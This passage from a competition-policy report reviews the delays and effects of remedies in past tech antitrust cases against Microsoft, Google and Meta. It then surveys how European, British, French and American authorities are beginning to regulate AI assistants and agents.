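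Both apps have since grown enormously. It is impossible to know whether they would have become serious competitors to Facebook, since Instagram might have failed or been sold to another company. But the authorities mostly judged the apps by what they already did, although the main risk depended on how they might develop.

Regulators also relied on what Facebook told them. In 2017 the Commission fined the company €110 million for saying it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts to Facebook accounts automatically, but left its approval of the WhatsApp purchase in place. Neither the WhatsApp clearance nor the Instagram one had an expiry date or a planned review. When the FTC sued in 2020 to undo both purchases, Facebook had owned Instagram for eight years.

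### Does early action depend on guessing?

Powell described the AOL condition as central planning for a high-tech industry. To impose it, the FCC had to guess that video messaging would become important, that AOL would dominate it, and that owning Time Warner's cable network would help.

The first guess was right, and so was the general idea that messaging could produce very large networks, but the other two guesses were wrong. People moved to messaging apps on their phones, and AOL closed its main messaging service in 2017. A restriction on AOL's video over Time Warner's cables could not have affected WhatsApp, so Powell's objection to this condition is convincing.

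The FCC considered the risk of guessing wrong and argued that the condition would do little harm if the new services turned out to be unimportant. But it overlooked the possibility that the services would be useful and AOL would not dominate them. That is roughly what happened, and the condition removed a competitor from the market for two and a half years.

A condition that may prove mistaken can still be worth imposing if it is cheap and easy to remove. Suppose a condition costs users $10 million in delayed services, lock-in would cost them $200 million, and the condition has a one-in-four chance of preventing lock-in. The condition is then worth imposing if lock-in is at least 20% likely. If it has only a one-in-twenty chance of working, it just breaks even when lock-in is certain. By this measure, the weak incentive for AOL's rivals to cooperate was as serious a problem as the FCC's poor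 forecast.

The AOL condition was at least easy to remove. The FCC lifted it less than five months after AOL asked, and it would have expired in January 2006 anyway. The Facebook clearances also relied on guesses about the future, but reversing them would have meant breaking up a company.

Regulators have to guess less when a rule applies to every firm. To introduce number portability, they only had to identify something that made it hard for customers to switch operators, without predicting which operator would lead or what people would use their phones for. Powell similarly argued that if connecting messaging services was good policy, the FCC should have required it of Microsoft and Yahoo too.

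The drawback of a general rule is that it takes longer. The FCC rejected one for messaging because AOL might have won before the rule was ready. That fear was reasonable, since the FCC's own portability rule for mobile phones took seven years to reach customers. A condition on a merger, by contrast, took effect as soon as the merger did.

A right to move an AI agent's memory and permissions to any rival would be useful whichever company led the market, so officials could start preparing it before they knew which one would. A ban on one company's shopping feature would depend on a forecast much like the FCC's, and would therefore need stronger evidence and an early expiry date.

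## Actions taken after one firm had won

Once a firm has won a digital market, remedies have typically come about five years after the first complaint, and most have barely changed the firm's share. The clearest exceptions are in Russia and Turkey, where rules for Android phones cut Google's share of searches by more than ten percentage points.

### Microsoft in the United States

The Justice Department and a group of states filed their second, larger case against Microsoft in May 1998, more than two years after the company began bundling Internet Explorer with Windows. By the time a judge ruled against Microsoft in April 2000, Internet Explorer's share of browser use was passing 80%. The judge ordered a break-up that June. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but reversed the break-up order, as the California Lawyers Association recounts. The company and the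 government then settled, and a court approved the terms in November 2002, four and a half years after the complaint.

Under the settlement, computer makers could install and display rival browsers, and Microsoft couldn't punish them for it. Microsoft also had to give other companies the technical information their programs needed to work with Windows. Microsoft was so slow to document the connections for server software that the court extended the settlement, which expired in May 2011.

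This came too late for Netscape, whose owner, AOL, broke up the browser team in July 2003. Internet Explorer's share of browser use fell from around 95% when the order was new to below half worldwide in September 2010, but the order probably caused little of that decline. It began after Mozilla released Firefox 1.0 in November 2004, when Microsoft hadn't released a major new version of its browser for three years. Most Firefox users downloaded it themselves, which they could have done without the order.

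### Did the Microsoft case make room for Google?

A more ambitious claim is that the case against Microsoft protected companies that didn't yet matter when it began. In the early 2000s, most people reached Google through Internet Explorer on Windows. Microsoft could have made its own search engine hard to avoid, or made Google slow and awkward to use. On this view, Microsoft held back because judges and officials were watching.

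Some episodes support this. In 2006 Google complained to the Justice Department about how the new Internet Explorer chose a search engine, and officials examined the design and decided that it left users enough choice. In 2007 Microsoft agreed to change the desktop search in Windows Vista after another complaint from Google. Google also paid Dell to install its software on new computers, the kind of deal that the settlement protected. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted Microsoft and that people would otherwise be using Windows on their phones instead of Android, though blaming the lawsuit was more flattering than admitting that Microsoft had been beaten.

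The opposing view is that the web and the smartphone would have weakened Microsoft anyway. Google was already popular by 2002, and it needed no contract with Microsoft because anyone could type in its address. The iPhone and Android didn't run on Windows, so the settlement's rules for computer makers didn't apply to them.

Three kinds of evidence could help tell these accounts apart:

- Microsoft's internal records from 2000 to 2008 might show plans to use Windows or Internet Explorer against Google, and whether the company dropped them on legal advice. This would be the most direct evidence.
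- If the settlement mattered, programs that depended on access to Windows should have recovered after 2002. RealPlayer, a rival to Microsoft's media player, didn't, and Firefox grew slowly, while websites flourished. This favours the second account, though websites also benefited if Microsoft was afraid to interfere with them.
- Microsoft might have become more aggressive once the order expired. It didn't obviously do so, but by 2011 it had already lost its hold on browsers, so this test is weak.

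The public evidence best fits a modest version of the first claim. The case may well have discouraged Microsoft from obstructing Google, but there is little evidence that the settlement itself changed any market share. If Gates is right that the case distracted Microsoft, the distraction came from the lawsuit rather than the remedy, and it began in 1998. A government can't count on a lawsuit having that effect, since another company might avoid the distraction by hiring more lawyers.

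### Microsoft in Europe

The European Commission extended its investigation of Microsoft to the company's media player in February 2000. In March 2004 it fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without the player. Microsoft put this version on sale in June 2005, but few customers wanted it because it cost the same as the full one. According to Microsoft, computer makers and shops had ordered 1,787 copies by the following spring, compared with 35.5 million copies of ordinary Windows XP.

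The same decision required Microsoft to give makers of rival server software the information they needed to connect to Windows. Microsoft disputed the price and the details, and the Commission didn't accept that it was complying until October 2007, more than three and a half years after the decision. An order to share technical information gives a firm more ways to delay than an order to stop enforcing a contract clause, which it can obey in a day.

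The browser case was quicker. The Norwegian company Opera complained in December 2007, and Microsoft offered a settlement two years later. From March 2010, European Windows users who had Internet Explorer as their default saw a choice screen listing several browsers.

Internet Explorer lost its lead in Europe to Firefox by the end of 2010. But it was losing users in other regions too, and Chrome was growing quickly everywhere, so the decline in Europe is weak evidence that the browser choice screen worked.

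A mistake by Microsoft provided better evidence. From May 2011 to July 2012, one version of Windows failed to display the browser choice screen to about 15 million users, and the European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million. Mozilla said that daily downloads of Firefox through the screen had fallen to about 20,000 before the repair and rose to about 50,000 after it. People did use the screen to get another browser, but the figures don't show how many kept using it or how many would have found Firefox anyway. Microsoft's commitment to show the screen expired at the end of 2014, when Chrome was already well ahead.

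### Google Shopping

The Google Shopping case took the longest to decide. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained in November 2009 that Google placed its own shopping results above those of rivals. The European Commission spent several years trying to negotiate a settlement before fining Google €2.4 billion in June 2017. Google began letting rival services bid for places in its shopping box that September, nearly eight years after the complaint.

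The harm in a case like this depends on how much a result's position matters. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that measured how display choices on Google and Bing affected clicks. Position mattered more when a query had many candidate results, as a search for a common product usually does. A comparison site that spent eight years low on the page would therefore have lost many potential visitors.

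Rival services appeared in the box after 2017, but many were advertising agencies placing shops' offers, not sites where people compared prices. Foundem and other early complainants said the remedy hadn't brought their visitors back. By then, a site that had lost its audience had much less to gain from an equal chance to bid.

### Android in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Google's contracts required phone makers that wanted its app store to also install its search app and browser. These contracts led to similar cases in several places, which makes it possible to compare remedies for the same conduct.

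In Europe, an industry group complained in March 2013, and the Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in July 2018. Google showed existing users a choice screen from April 2019. The screen appeared the first time someone opened the Google Play app store after an update, according to the online appendix to *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo. It offered five search apps and five browsers, and people could install as many as they liked. From March 2020, a different screen appeared on new phones only. Google auctioned the places beside its own, so a small search engine had to outbid others to be listed. Google made the places free in 2021.

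Russia moved much faster. Its main search company, Yandex, complained in February 2015, and the competition authority ruled against Google that September. Google settled in April 2017, and a choice screen reached existing Android phones that August. Yandex's share of searches on Russian Android phones rose from under 40% to over half in about two years, by its own figures. Later figures are harder to interpret because Russia began requiring new phones to carry Russian software in 2021.

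Turkey barred Google from requiring phone makers to set its search engine as the default, which left Yandex free to negotiate for the position. Turkey didn't use a choice screen.

Decarolis and colleagues (2025) compared search shares on mobile devices before and after each change with shares in countries where nothing had changed, which helps to separate a remedy's effect from trends that affect every country. They estimated that Google's share fell by less than one percentage point in Europe and by more than ten in both Russia and Turkey. In an earlier column for VoxEU, published in 2022, they had estimated falls of less than two points in Europe, seven in Russia and 12 in Turkey. The exact numbers depend on the method, but both sets of estimates show a much smaller fall in Europe than in Russia or Turkey.

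One explanation for the gap is that the remedies reached different numbers of people. A screen that appears only on new phones reaches users gradually, as they replace their old ones. If people keep a phone for three years and 3% of those who see the screen choose a rival, the leader loses about one percentage point a year for three years, and its share then levels off.

Yandex's reputation probably mattered as much, since Russians already knew it and many thought it was as good as Google. No rival to Google had that position across Europe, so Europeans who saw the screen were choosing between Google and search engines they might never have heard of.

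### Why asking people to choose changes so little

*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) points out that regulators increasingly rely on choice screens despite limited evidence that these screens can reshape a market. The most informative test so far is a field experiment with desktop search users in the United States, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026). The experiment separated three reasons people might stay with Google: switching takes effort, they believe the alternatives are worse, or they don't think about switching.

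In a study by Allcott and colleagues, some Google users had to actively choose a search engine, which removed most of the effort of switching. Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, according to an earlier version of the study. This is close to the European result, although one study covers desktop computers and the other phones.

Other Google users accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks. Their opinion of Bing improved, and about a third preferred to keep using it when the payment ended. For another group, the researchers changed the default from Google to Bing. Many never changed it back, though they could. Some may have decided they liked Bing, but the researchers think many weren't paying attention.

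The researchers then used these results in a model of the whole market, which showed that removing all three obstacles would roughly double Bing's share. Google would still be far ahead. In their ProMarket summary, the researchers accept that Google is the better search engine but say that users overestimate how much better it is.

With a choice screen, people therefore choose based on beliefs that may be wrong, without a chance to test them. This works if they already know and like the rival, as in Russia. Otherwise, a free trial or a default that people can change back should work better. The same probably applies to AI agents. People may need weeks to learn whether they trust an agent with their bank account, while they can judge a search engine in an afternoon.

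Theory also suggests caution. *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* finds that choice screens benefit users at first but can deprive the weaker firm of the scale it needs to improve. Decarolis and Li are more hopeful in *Regulating Online Search in the EU*. In their model, a choice screen is more effective when other rules also improve rivals' quality and let users move their data.

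#### Browsers since 2024

Europe tried again in March 2024, when the Digital Markets Act required browser choice screens on iPhones and Android phones. The makers of smaller browsers reported quick gains. Brave said its daily installations on iPhones in the European Union rose from about 7,500 to 11,000. Mozilla later reported that daily Firefox users on iPhones had roughly doubled in Germany and France.

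These gains started from a very low base. If the European Union has about 100 million iPhone users, an extra 3,500 installations a day would reach 1.3% of them in a year, even if nobody deleted the app. Safari and Chrome still handle the great majority of mobile browsing in Europe. The screens seem to have made small browsers more viable without threatening the leaders, much as one would expect from the studies of search.

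### Google search in the United States

Google began paying Apple for exclusive default placement in the Safari browser in 2005, after worrying that Yahoo might replace it. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) reports that Apple asked for more freedom in 2009 and 2012, and that Google refused to share revenue without exclusivity. By 2021, Google was paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile operators $26.3 billion a year. Its share of American searches grew from 80% in 2009 to nearly 90% in 2020.

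The government sued Google in October 2020, 15 years after the company's first exclusive deal with Apple. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. About half of American searches went through places covered by the exclusive contracts, which gave Google far more user data than its rivals. Google used 13 months of user data to train one part of its ranking system, and Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

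The market changed during the case. The two sides finished gathering evidence for the first trial in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time Mehta considered remedies in 2025, AI assistants had become the most promising competitors to Google search.

#### What the remedy requires

In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or a possible later sale of Android, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). He also declined to require choice screens, partly because nobody had shown that they increased competition between search engines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its final judgment on December 5. The judgment took effect 60 days later, in February 2026, and will last six years unless the court changes it.

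Google may still pay to be the default, but its contracts can't run for more than a year or stop a partner from offering rivals. It must give approved competitors some data from its web index and its users, and supply them with search results for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use these results for up to 40% of its searches. The limit then falls to encourage competitors to build their own systems.

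The judgment covers AI products too. Google can't require phone makers to install Gemini as a condition of getting the Play Store, or pay them to keep rival assistants off their phones. A contract that makes Gemini the default in Siri or Safari must expire after a year and let Apple promote competitors. AI companies can also get Google's data and search results if they have a plan to compete in search.

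These terms fit consumer assistants better than other agents. The judgment defines an AI product by its ability to answer questions on a wide range of topics, which describes ChatGPT but probably not a specialised coding or shopping agent. The right to Google's search results also covers only queries from "human end users" and excludes synthetic ones. The judgment doesn't specify whether searches count when a person gives an agent one instruction and the agent makes 50 searches to carry it out. If they don't, the products that most need the remedy will benefit least from it.

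#### The appeal, and the slow start

Both sides appealed early in 2026. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports Google's argument that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine for their users. The government wants the court to ban Google from paying for default placement. Mehta had accepted that distributors would have reason to stay with Google as long as it could pay more than its rivals, but he feared that a ban would hurt distributors and possibly consumers.

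In October the Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to hear the search appeal as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027.

The limits on contracts could start at once, but the other measures needed new institutions. The court appointed the first three members of a technical committee in January 2026, according to the US Department of Justice. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Judge Mehta refused in May to suspend the judgment during the appeal because data sharing was "still months away". In August the parties were still discussing who would cover the committee's staff if someone sued them, according to another filing by the department. It is too early to look for an effect on Google's share, even six years after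 the complaint.

Some economists already think the remedy is too weak. They told the appeals court that Google should be allowed to buy default placement on only a fraction of devices, according to MLex's *Economists, scholars propose 'pay for half' remedy* (2026). This would expose many people to another search engine, an approach that worked in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* warns that reserving some defaults for a challenger can make both firms compete less. Letting several rivals bid for the remaining devices would reduce that risk.

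Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* draws the opposite lesson, arguing that AI disrupted Google's business while the court was still deciding what to do, and that this shows the limits of competition law in a fast-moving market. The US Department of Justice sees the same events as a reason to act quickly, since Google could use its search profits to defeat new competitors before they are established. Both could be right about search, but the government's worry is more relevant to AI agents, because a company that loses searches to AI assistants may not be hurt much if it owns the assistants.

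### The FTC's loss against Meta

In December 2020 the FTC sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Almost five years later, in November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, by then called Meta. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, not just in the past. The FTC defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, but Judge Boasberg found that people now used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers. Posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. When TikTok was unavailable, many users switched to Meta's apps, and when Meta's apps were unavailable, many switched to TikTok, so he concluded that TikTok belonged in the same market.

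The delay therefore weakened the case as well as any possible remedy. The court didn't need to decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2015 and lost it by 2025, or never had one. The ruling gives firms a good reason to make cases against them last as long as possible.

American authorities have also found it hard to get structural remedies. By September 2026, they had tried and failed three times to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

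### Delays and results

The table counts time from when a company complained to an authority or an authority opened its own inquiry. For the American cases, it counts from when the government sued, which makes them look quicker than they were because officials had already investigated for months or years. The dates when the conduct began are approximate.

| Case | Conduct began | Complaint or inquiry | Decision | Remedy first working | Years from complaint to remedy | Remedy ends |
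| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, United States | c. 1996 | May 1998 | April 2000 | November 2002 | 4.5 | May 2011 |
| Microsoft's media player, EU | 1999 | February 2000 | March 2004 | June 2005 | 5.3 | Still in force |
| Microsoft's browser, EU | c. 1996 | December 2007 | December 2009 | March 2010 | 2.2 | December 2014 |
| Google Shopping, EU | 2008 | November 2009 | June 2017 | September 2017 | 7.8 | Still in force |
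| Google's Android, EU | 2011 | March 2013 | July 2018 | April 2019 | 6.1 | Still in force |
| Google's Android, Russia | c. 2014 | February 2015 | September 2015 | August 2017 | 2.5 | c. 2024 |
| Google search, United States | 2005 | October 2020 | August 2024 | February 2026, contracts only | 5.3 | February 2032 |
| Meta, United States | 2012 | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | – | – | – |

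In the seven cases with a remedy, the median delay from complaint to remedy was 5.3 years. The eight contests with a clear winner lasted a median of 4.5 years, so a complaint filed on the first day of a typical contest would have led to a remedy only after the contest had ended. The two quickest remedies, over browsers in Europe and Android in Russia, both came from settlements in which the company agreed to a choice screen.

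Speed didn't guarantee results. These are the effects on the leader's share:

| Remedy | Effect | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Android choice screen, Russia | Google lost 7 to more than 10 points | At least until 2021, when other rules began to affect the figures |
| Ban on required defaults, Turkey | Google lost more than 10 points | Not known |
| Android choice screens, EU | Google lost less than 1 or 2 points | Not known |
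| Browser choice screen, EU | More downloads for rivals, effect on share unclear | Downloads fell when the screen failed |
| Windows without a media player, EU | None | – |
| Settlement with Microsoft, United States | Large fall in browser share, probably for other reasons | Microsoft never recovered its lead |
| Places for rivals in Google Shopping, EU | More rivals listed, little sign of recovery for the early complainants | – |
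| Limits on Google's search contracts, United States | Too early to measure | – |

The two remedies that clearly worked, in Russia and Turkey, had a strong local competitor ready to benefit. One also reached people who already owned a phone, and the other opened the default itself to competition. These remedies created a serious rival to Google, which remained one of the two main search engines in both countries. The weakest remedy left the old default in place and offered people a worse product at the same price.

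## What authorities are doing about AI agents, and how long it takes

European authorities have begun to act on AI assistants within months, compared with a median of more than five years in the older cases. The fastest orders only required a company to resume something it had done before. Orders that need new engineering won't take full effect until 2027 or 2028.

| Action | Opened | Decision | Effect due | Months from opening to effect |
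| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival assistants on WhatsApp, EU | December 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 6 |
| Google's search data, EU | January 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 12 |
| Android features for rival assistants, EU | January 2026 | July 2026 | August 2027 | 18 |
| Several assistants listening for voice commands at once, EU | January 2026 | July 2026 | August 2028 | 30 |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, EU | November 2025 | Target: November 2026 | May 2027 at the earliest | 18 |
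| AI agents inquiry, France | January 2026 | July 2026 | None: advice only | – |
| Google search, UK | January 2025 | October 2025 | Depends on later rules | – |

The binding orders all concern companies that were already powerful in an older market, such as messaging or phone software. None applies to a company because its AI agent is outcompeting others.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp. Their makers used a connection that Meta offers to businesses. In October 2025, Meta announced that from January 15 it would ban every general-purpose assistant except its own.

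The European Commission opened an investigation into Meta in December and sent it formal objections in February. In March, Meta let its rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission considered as bad as the ban. On June 9, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

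This was an interim measure, a temporary order that applies while an investigation continues. To impose one, the Commission has to show that the company appears to be breaking the law and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm. It had last used this power in 2019. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, explained that without the order, the market might have tipped by the end of the investigation. The order expires in June 2029 if the investigation is still open then.

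The Commission could move quickly partly because Meta had nothing to build, and the law also made the case easier. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, a dominant company that has never shared a service usually has to open it only if rivals can't compete without it. The test is easier to meet when the company withdraws access it once gave. That difference also gives other companies a reason never to open their services.

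Italy's competition authority acted even faster. When Meta announced the ban, the authority had already been investigating Meta's assistant since July 2025. On December 22, 68 days after the announcement and before the ban took effect, it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. The Commission took 237 days, and rivals spent five months either shut out or facing the fee.

Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other large companies would get a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint about price has some merit, but setting a fair fee could have taken years, as it did when Microsoft and the Commission argued over the price of technical information for server software.

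The full decision, which the Commission published on October 20, also rejects Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to the MLex article *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The order could still fail. In 2001 the EU's court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health within a few months, and the Commission later withdrew them. After the five-day deadline passed, Steptoe also noted that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access.

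### Google's phones and search data

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) gives fixed duties to "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach customers. Google has had to meet these duties since March 2024, including letting other companies' software work with Android and sharing anonymised search data with other search engines.

On January 27, 2026, the European Commission opened two proceedings to spell out what Google must do. It finished both on July 16, within its six-month limit. The decisions are binding, but this procedure can't lead to a fine. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission has to open another case.

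#### Search data for chatbots

AI chatbots that search the web may receive Google's search data. Google's earlier offer excluded them. It also removed 90% to 100% of unique searches, so hardly anyone wanted it. The search-data page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says two years of talks had failed to fix these problems.

From January 2027, Google must share data on what people searched for, which results they saw and what they clicked on. Each recipient can have the data for up to five years, at a price based on the cost of sharing it. Recipients may use it to improve their search functions but not to train general-purpose AI models. The data could help a consumer assistant find a current train timetable, but it won't help a coding agent that doesn't search the web.

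The entry conditions could also exclude some serious competitors. A company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years, or be less than two years old and have raised over €50 million. Anthropic dates from 2021 and added web search to Claude in 2025, so it is too old to qualify as a new company and may have to wait until some time in 2027 to meet the two-year search requirement.

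#### Android features for rival agents

The Android decision matters more for agents. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android phones, on which Google reserves many functions for Gemini. The Android page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must let rivals use for free by August 1, 2027. They include a voice command like "Hey Google" and screen automation, which lets an agent open a supermarket's app in the background and order everything on a shopping list. A rival doesn't have to be the phone's default assistant to use these features.

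Google may require certification for five of the features, including screen automation, access to data stored by other apps, and carrying out tasks inside them. It must publish the final conditions by May 2027 and decide each application within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that the April draft did not give Google this discretion. The restriction is understandable, since a malicious agent with these powers could empty a bank account. But these are also the features that turn a chatbot into an agent, so Google will help decide which of its competitors can offer one.

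#### Counting from the right date

Google challenged both decisions in court on September 29. It argues that sharing search data could expose people's private searches (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). Google also asked the court to suspend the orders, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). A suspension could delay rivals for longer than the proceedings took.

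Even without one, the process was slower than the 12 and 18 months in the table suggest. Google's duties began in March 2024, so the data will arrive 34 months late and the Android features about 41 months late. The DMA meant the Commission didn't have to prove that Google had broken competition law, but it didn't prevent two years of argument over what the duties meant.

### Cloud services, France, Britain and the United States

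In November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing. Two concern whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should become gatekeepers although they don't meet the usual thresholds, and the Commission aimed to finish these within 12 months. It has 18 months to finish the third, which concerns whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services. A new gatekeeper gets six months to comply, so the table gives May 2027 as the earliest date for any effect. These cases matter to agent makers that rent their models through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and compete with those companies' agents.

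France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, began its inquiry into AI agents in January 2026 and finished in July. It consulted companies and tested two agents itself to see how they recommended products and cited sources, according to its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). Its six recommendations rely mainly on existing law and non-binding guidelines. The authority can apply French and EU competition law, but only the EU's institutions can change the DMA.

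Six months is quick for a study of a whole market, but the resulting opinion is not binding. The study's main value is that the authority now knows the companies, the technology and the likely complaints. Italy's head start in the WhatsApp case suggests that this knowledge could save months in a later case.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, after a nine-month investigation. The status covers the AI answers inside Google's search engine but not the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that exclusion under review. The status imposes no duties by itself, so the CMA has to consult on each rule and then adopt it.

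The United States has no comparable law. In January 2024, the FTC opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It published a report a year later without ordering any changes. The strongest American measures are the limits on Gemini contracts in the Google search judgment, and the government had to prove that Google had a long-standing monopoly in search to get them.

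### Legal triggers for acting before dominance

Competition law mostly restrains companies that are already dominant. Several laws allow governments to act earlier, but AI agents fit them only partly.

#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three conditions:

- It has yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion.
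- One of its listed services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has had that many users in each of the last three financial years.

The DMA's list of services includes search engines and virtual assistants but doesn't mention AI agents. ICLE therefore argues that standalone agents may fall outside the law however large they become. This became less certain in July, when the Commission decided that chatbots with search functions qualify for Google data that the DMA reserves for search engine providers. It would be awkward for the Commission to treat ChatGPT as a search engine when it receives data but not when deciding whether it has duties of its own. The DMA also defines a virtual assistant broadly, as software that handles requests and gives access to other services, which is close to what an agent does.

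The three-year condition is the bigger obstacle. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 41 million monthly EU users in the six months to March 2025 and 120 million in the next six months. If 2025 is the first year above the threshold, the third is 2027. OpenAI would then have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028, the Commission could designate it around May, and the duties would apply from about November 2028. The duties could apply sooner if the Commission classified all of ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, because the chatbot is older than its search function.

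The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, including one that doesn't yet have an entrenched position but will foreseeably have one soon. This last provision best fits a market that is starting to tip. Under it, the Commission can apply only some of the duties, such as those on switching, portability and interoperability.

An investigation isn't much faster, though. It should take about 12 months and compliance another six, so if it opened in January 2027, the obligations would apply from mid-2028. A simple case can go more quickly. The Commission designated Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024, less than eight months after opening its investigation. It did so partly because it expected user numbers to pass the threshold soon.

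#### Germany's rule against tipping

Section 20(3a) of Germany's competition act, in force since January 2021, applies to companies with "superior market power", a lower threshold than dominance. Such a company may not obstruct competitors in building their own network effects if this seriously threatens competition. A typical form of obstruction is stopping customers from multi-homing, or using competing services at the same time.

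A Berlin court applied the rule within months. In April 2021 it stopped ImmoScout24, a property-listing site, from offering estate agents discounts for publishing their listings there first. A shopping agent that gave retailers better terms for keeping their offers away from other shopping agents would be in a similar position. The rule is less useful against an assistant that keeps users through stored memory, because memory makes switching harder without creating a network effect. The rule also requires some obstructive conduct, so a company that tips the market simply by growing doesn't break it.

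#### Britain and the United States

Before giving a company strategic market status, the CMA must look at least five years ahead and judge whether the company's market power is substantial and entrenched. The company must also have strategic significance, for example because many other businesses depend on its service. Forecasts count as evidence, but the market power must already exist. The company must also have turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Google, Microsoft and Meta easily meet this requirement. OpenAI's worldwide revenue of $13 billion in 2025 was below the £25 billion threshold, but at its rate of growth it won't stay below it for long.

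If the CMA investigated consumer assistants now, it would have to explain why ChatGPT's lead will last even though its share of users fell by more than ten percentage points in 2025. That would be difficult. It may be easier in two years, when more users have agents with access to their accounts, but waiting would delay any intervention.

American law prohibits attempting to monopolise a market as well as monopolising one. To prove an attempt, the government must show anticompetitive conduct, intent to monopolise and a "dangerous probability" of success. Courts seldom find that probability when a company has much less than half the market. Agranat and Gal's bargaining loop might already work for an agent with 25% of shoppers, but an attempted monopolisation case against that agent would probably fail.

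### Measures that need no dominant company

A government could avoid these tests with rules for every supplier, as it did with phone numbers.

**Memory portability** already has a legal basis in Europe. The EU's data protection law lets people take personal data they have provided to a company of any size, normally within a month. But it doesn't cover conclusions an agent has drawn about its user, and it doesn't transfer permissions. For business customers, the EU's Data Act, which probably covers many workplace agents, limits the notice period for leaving a cloud service to two months and bans switching charges from January 2027.

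Agent makers would have to do most of the work, by agreeing on a common format and both exporting and importing data in it. Banks, pharmacies and other services would have to check a user's identity and then let her move an existing permission to a new agent. Data protection authorities could set the deadline for a transfer, but they have no authority over whether a pharmacy connects to a particular agent. Legislators or each industry's regulators would have to address that.

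**Open governance of agent protocols** would keep any one company from changing the rules to suit its own agent. The company that wrote a protocol would hand it to a neutral body, as Anthropic did with MCP, which would publish changes in advance and give merchants and makers of rival agents a vote. EU competition guidelines already favour standards that anyone can help to write and use on fair terms, and they apply to agreements between companies that aren't dominant. Governments could add pressure by buying only agents that support such protocols. Open governance could start within months if the companies cooperated, but otherwise officials would need a legal case or a new law.

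**Limits on exclusive defaults** would apply to agent makers and to the phone makers, browser companies and mobile operators they pay. It would be better to allow payment for a default but prohibit exclusivity and limit contracts to a year, as the American judgment does for Google alone. A ban on all default deals would go too far, because small companies use them to reach customers, as Perplexity does on Samsung phones. A competition authority could enforce these limits without a technical committee, because contracts are easy to inspect.

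The limit on contracts would probably work fastest of the three, because it requires no engineering and would apply before most people choose their first agent. Portability takes longer and helps most once users have something they would lose by switching agents.

### The dispute over acting early

The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, wants governments to act before agent markets lock in. Its paper *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. The institute has long favoured structural remedies, such as separating cloud computing from large technology companies' other businesses.

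The argument for separation is strongest where one company controls something its rivals need. Google's 11 Android features are an example. As long as Google owns both Android and Gemini, it gains from every delay or awkward setting that a rival faces, and officials have to find and correct each one. A separate owner of Android would have no reason to favour Gemini. Waiting also seems to make separation harder, since American authorities have failed in three attempts to break up large technology companies.

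ICLE replies that integration often improves products and lowers costs. A phone's own assistant may work better because the same engineers design the phone and the assistant. Restrictions on large companies could also protect ChatGPT, the current leader, since Google and Meta are among the few companies able to challenge it. Judge Mehta made a similar point when he refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its own products.

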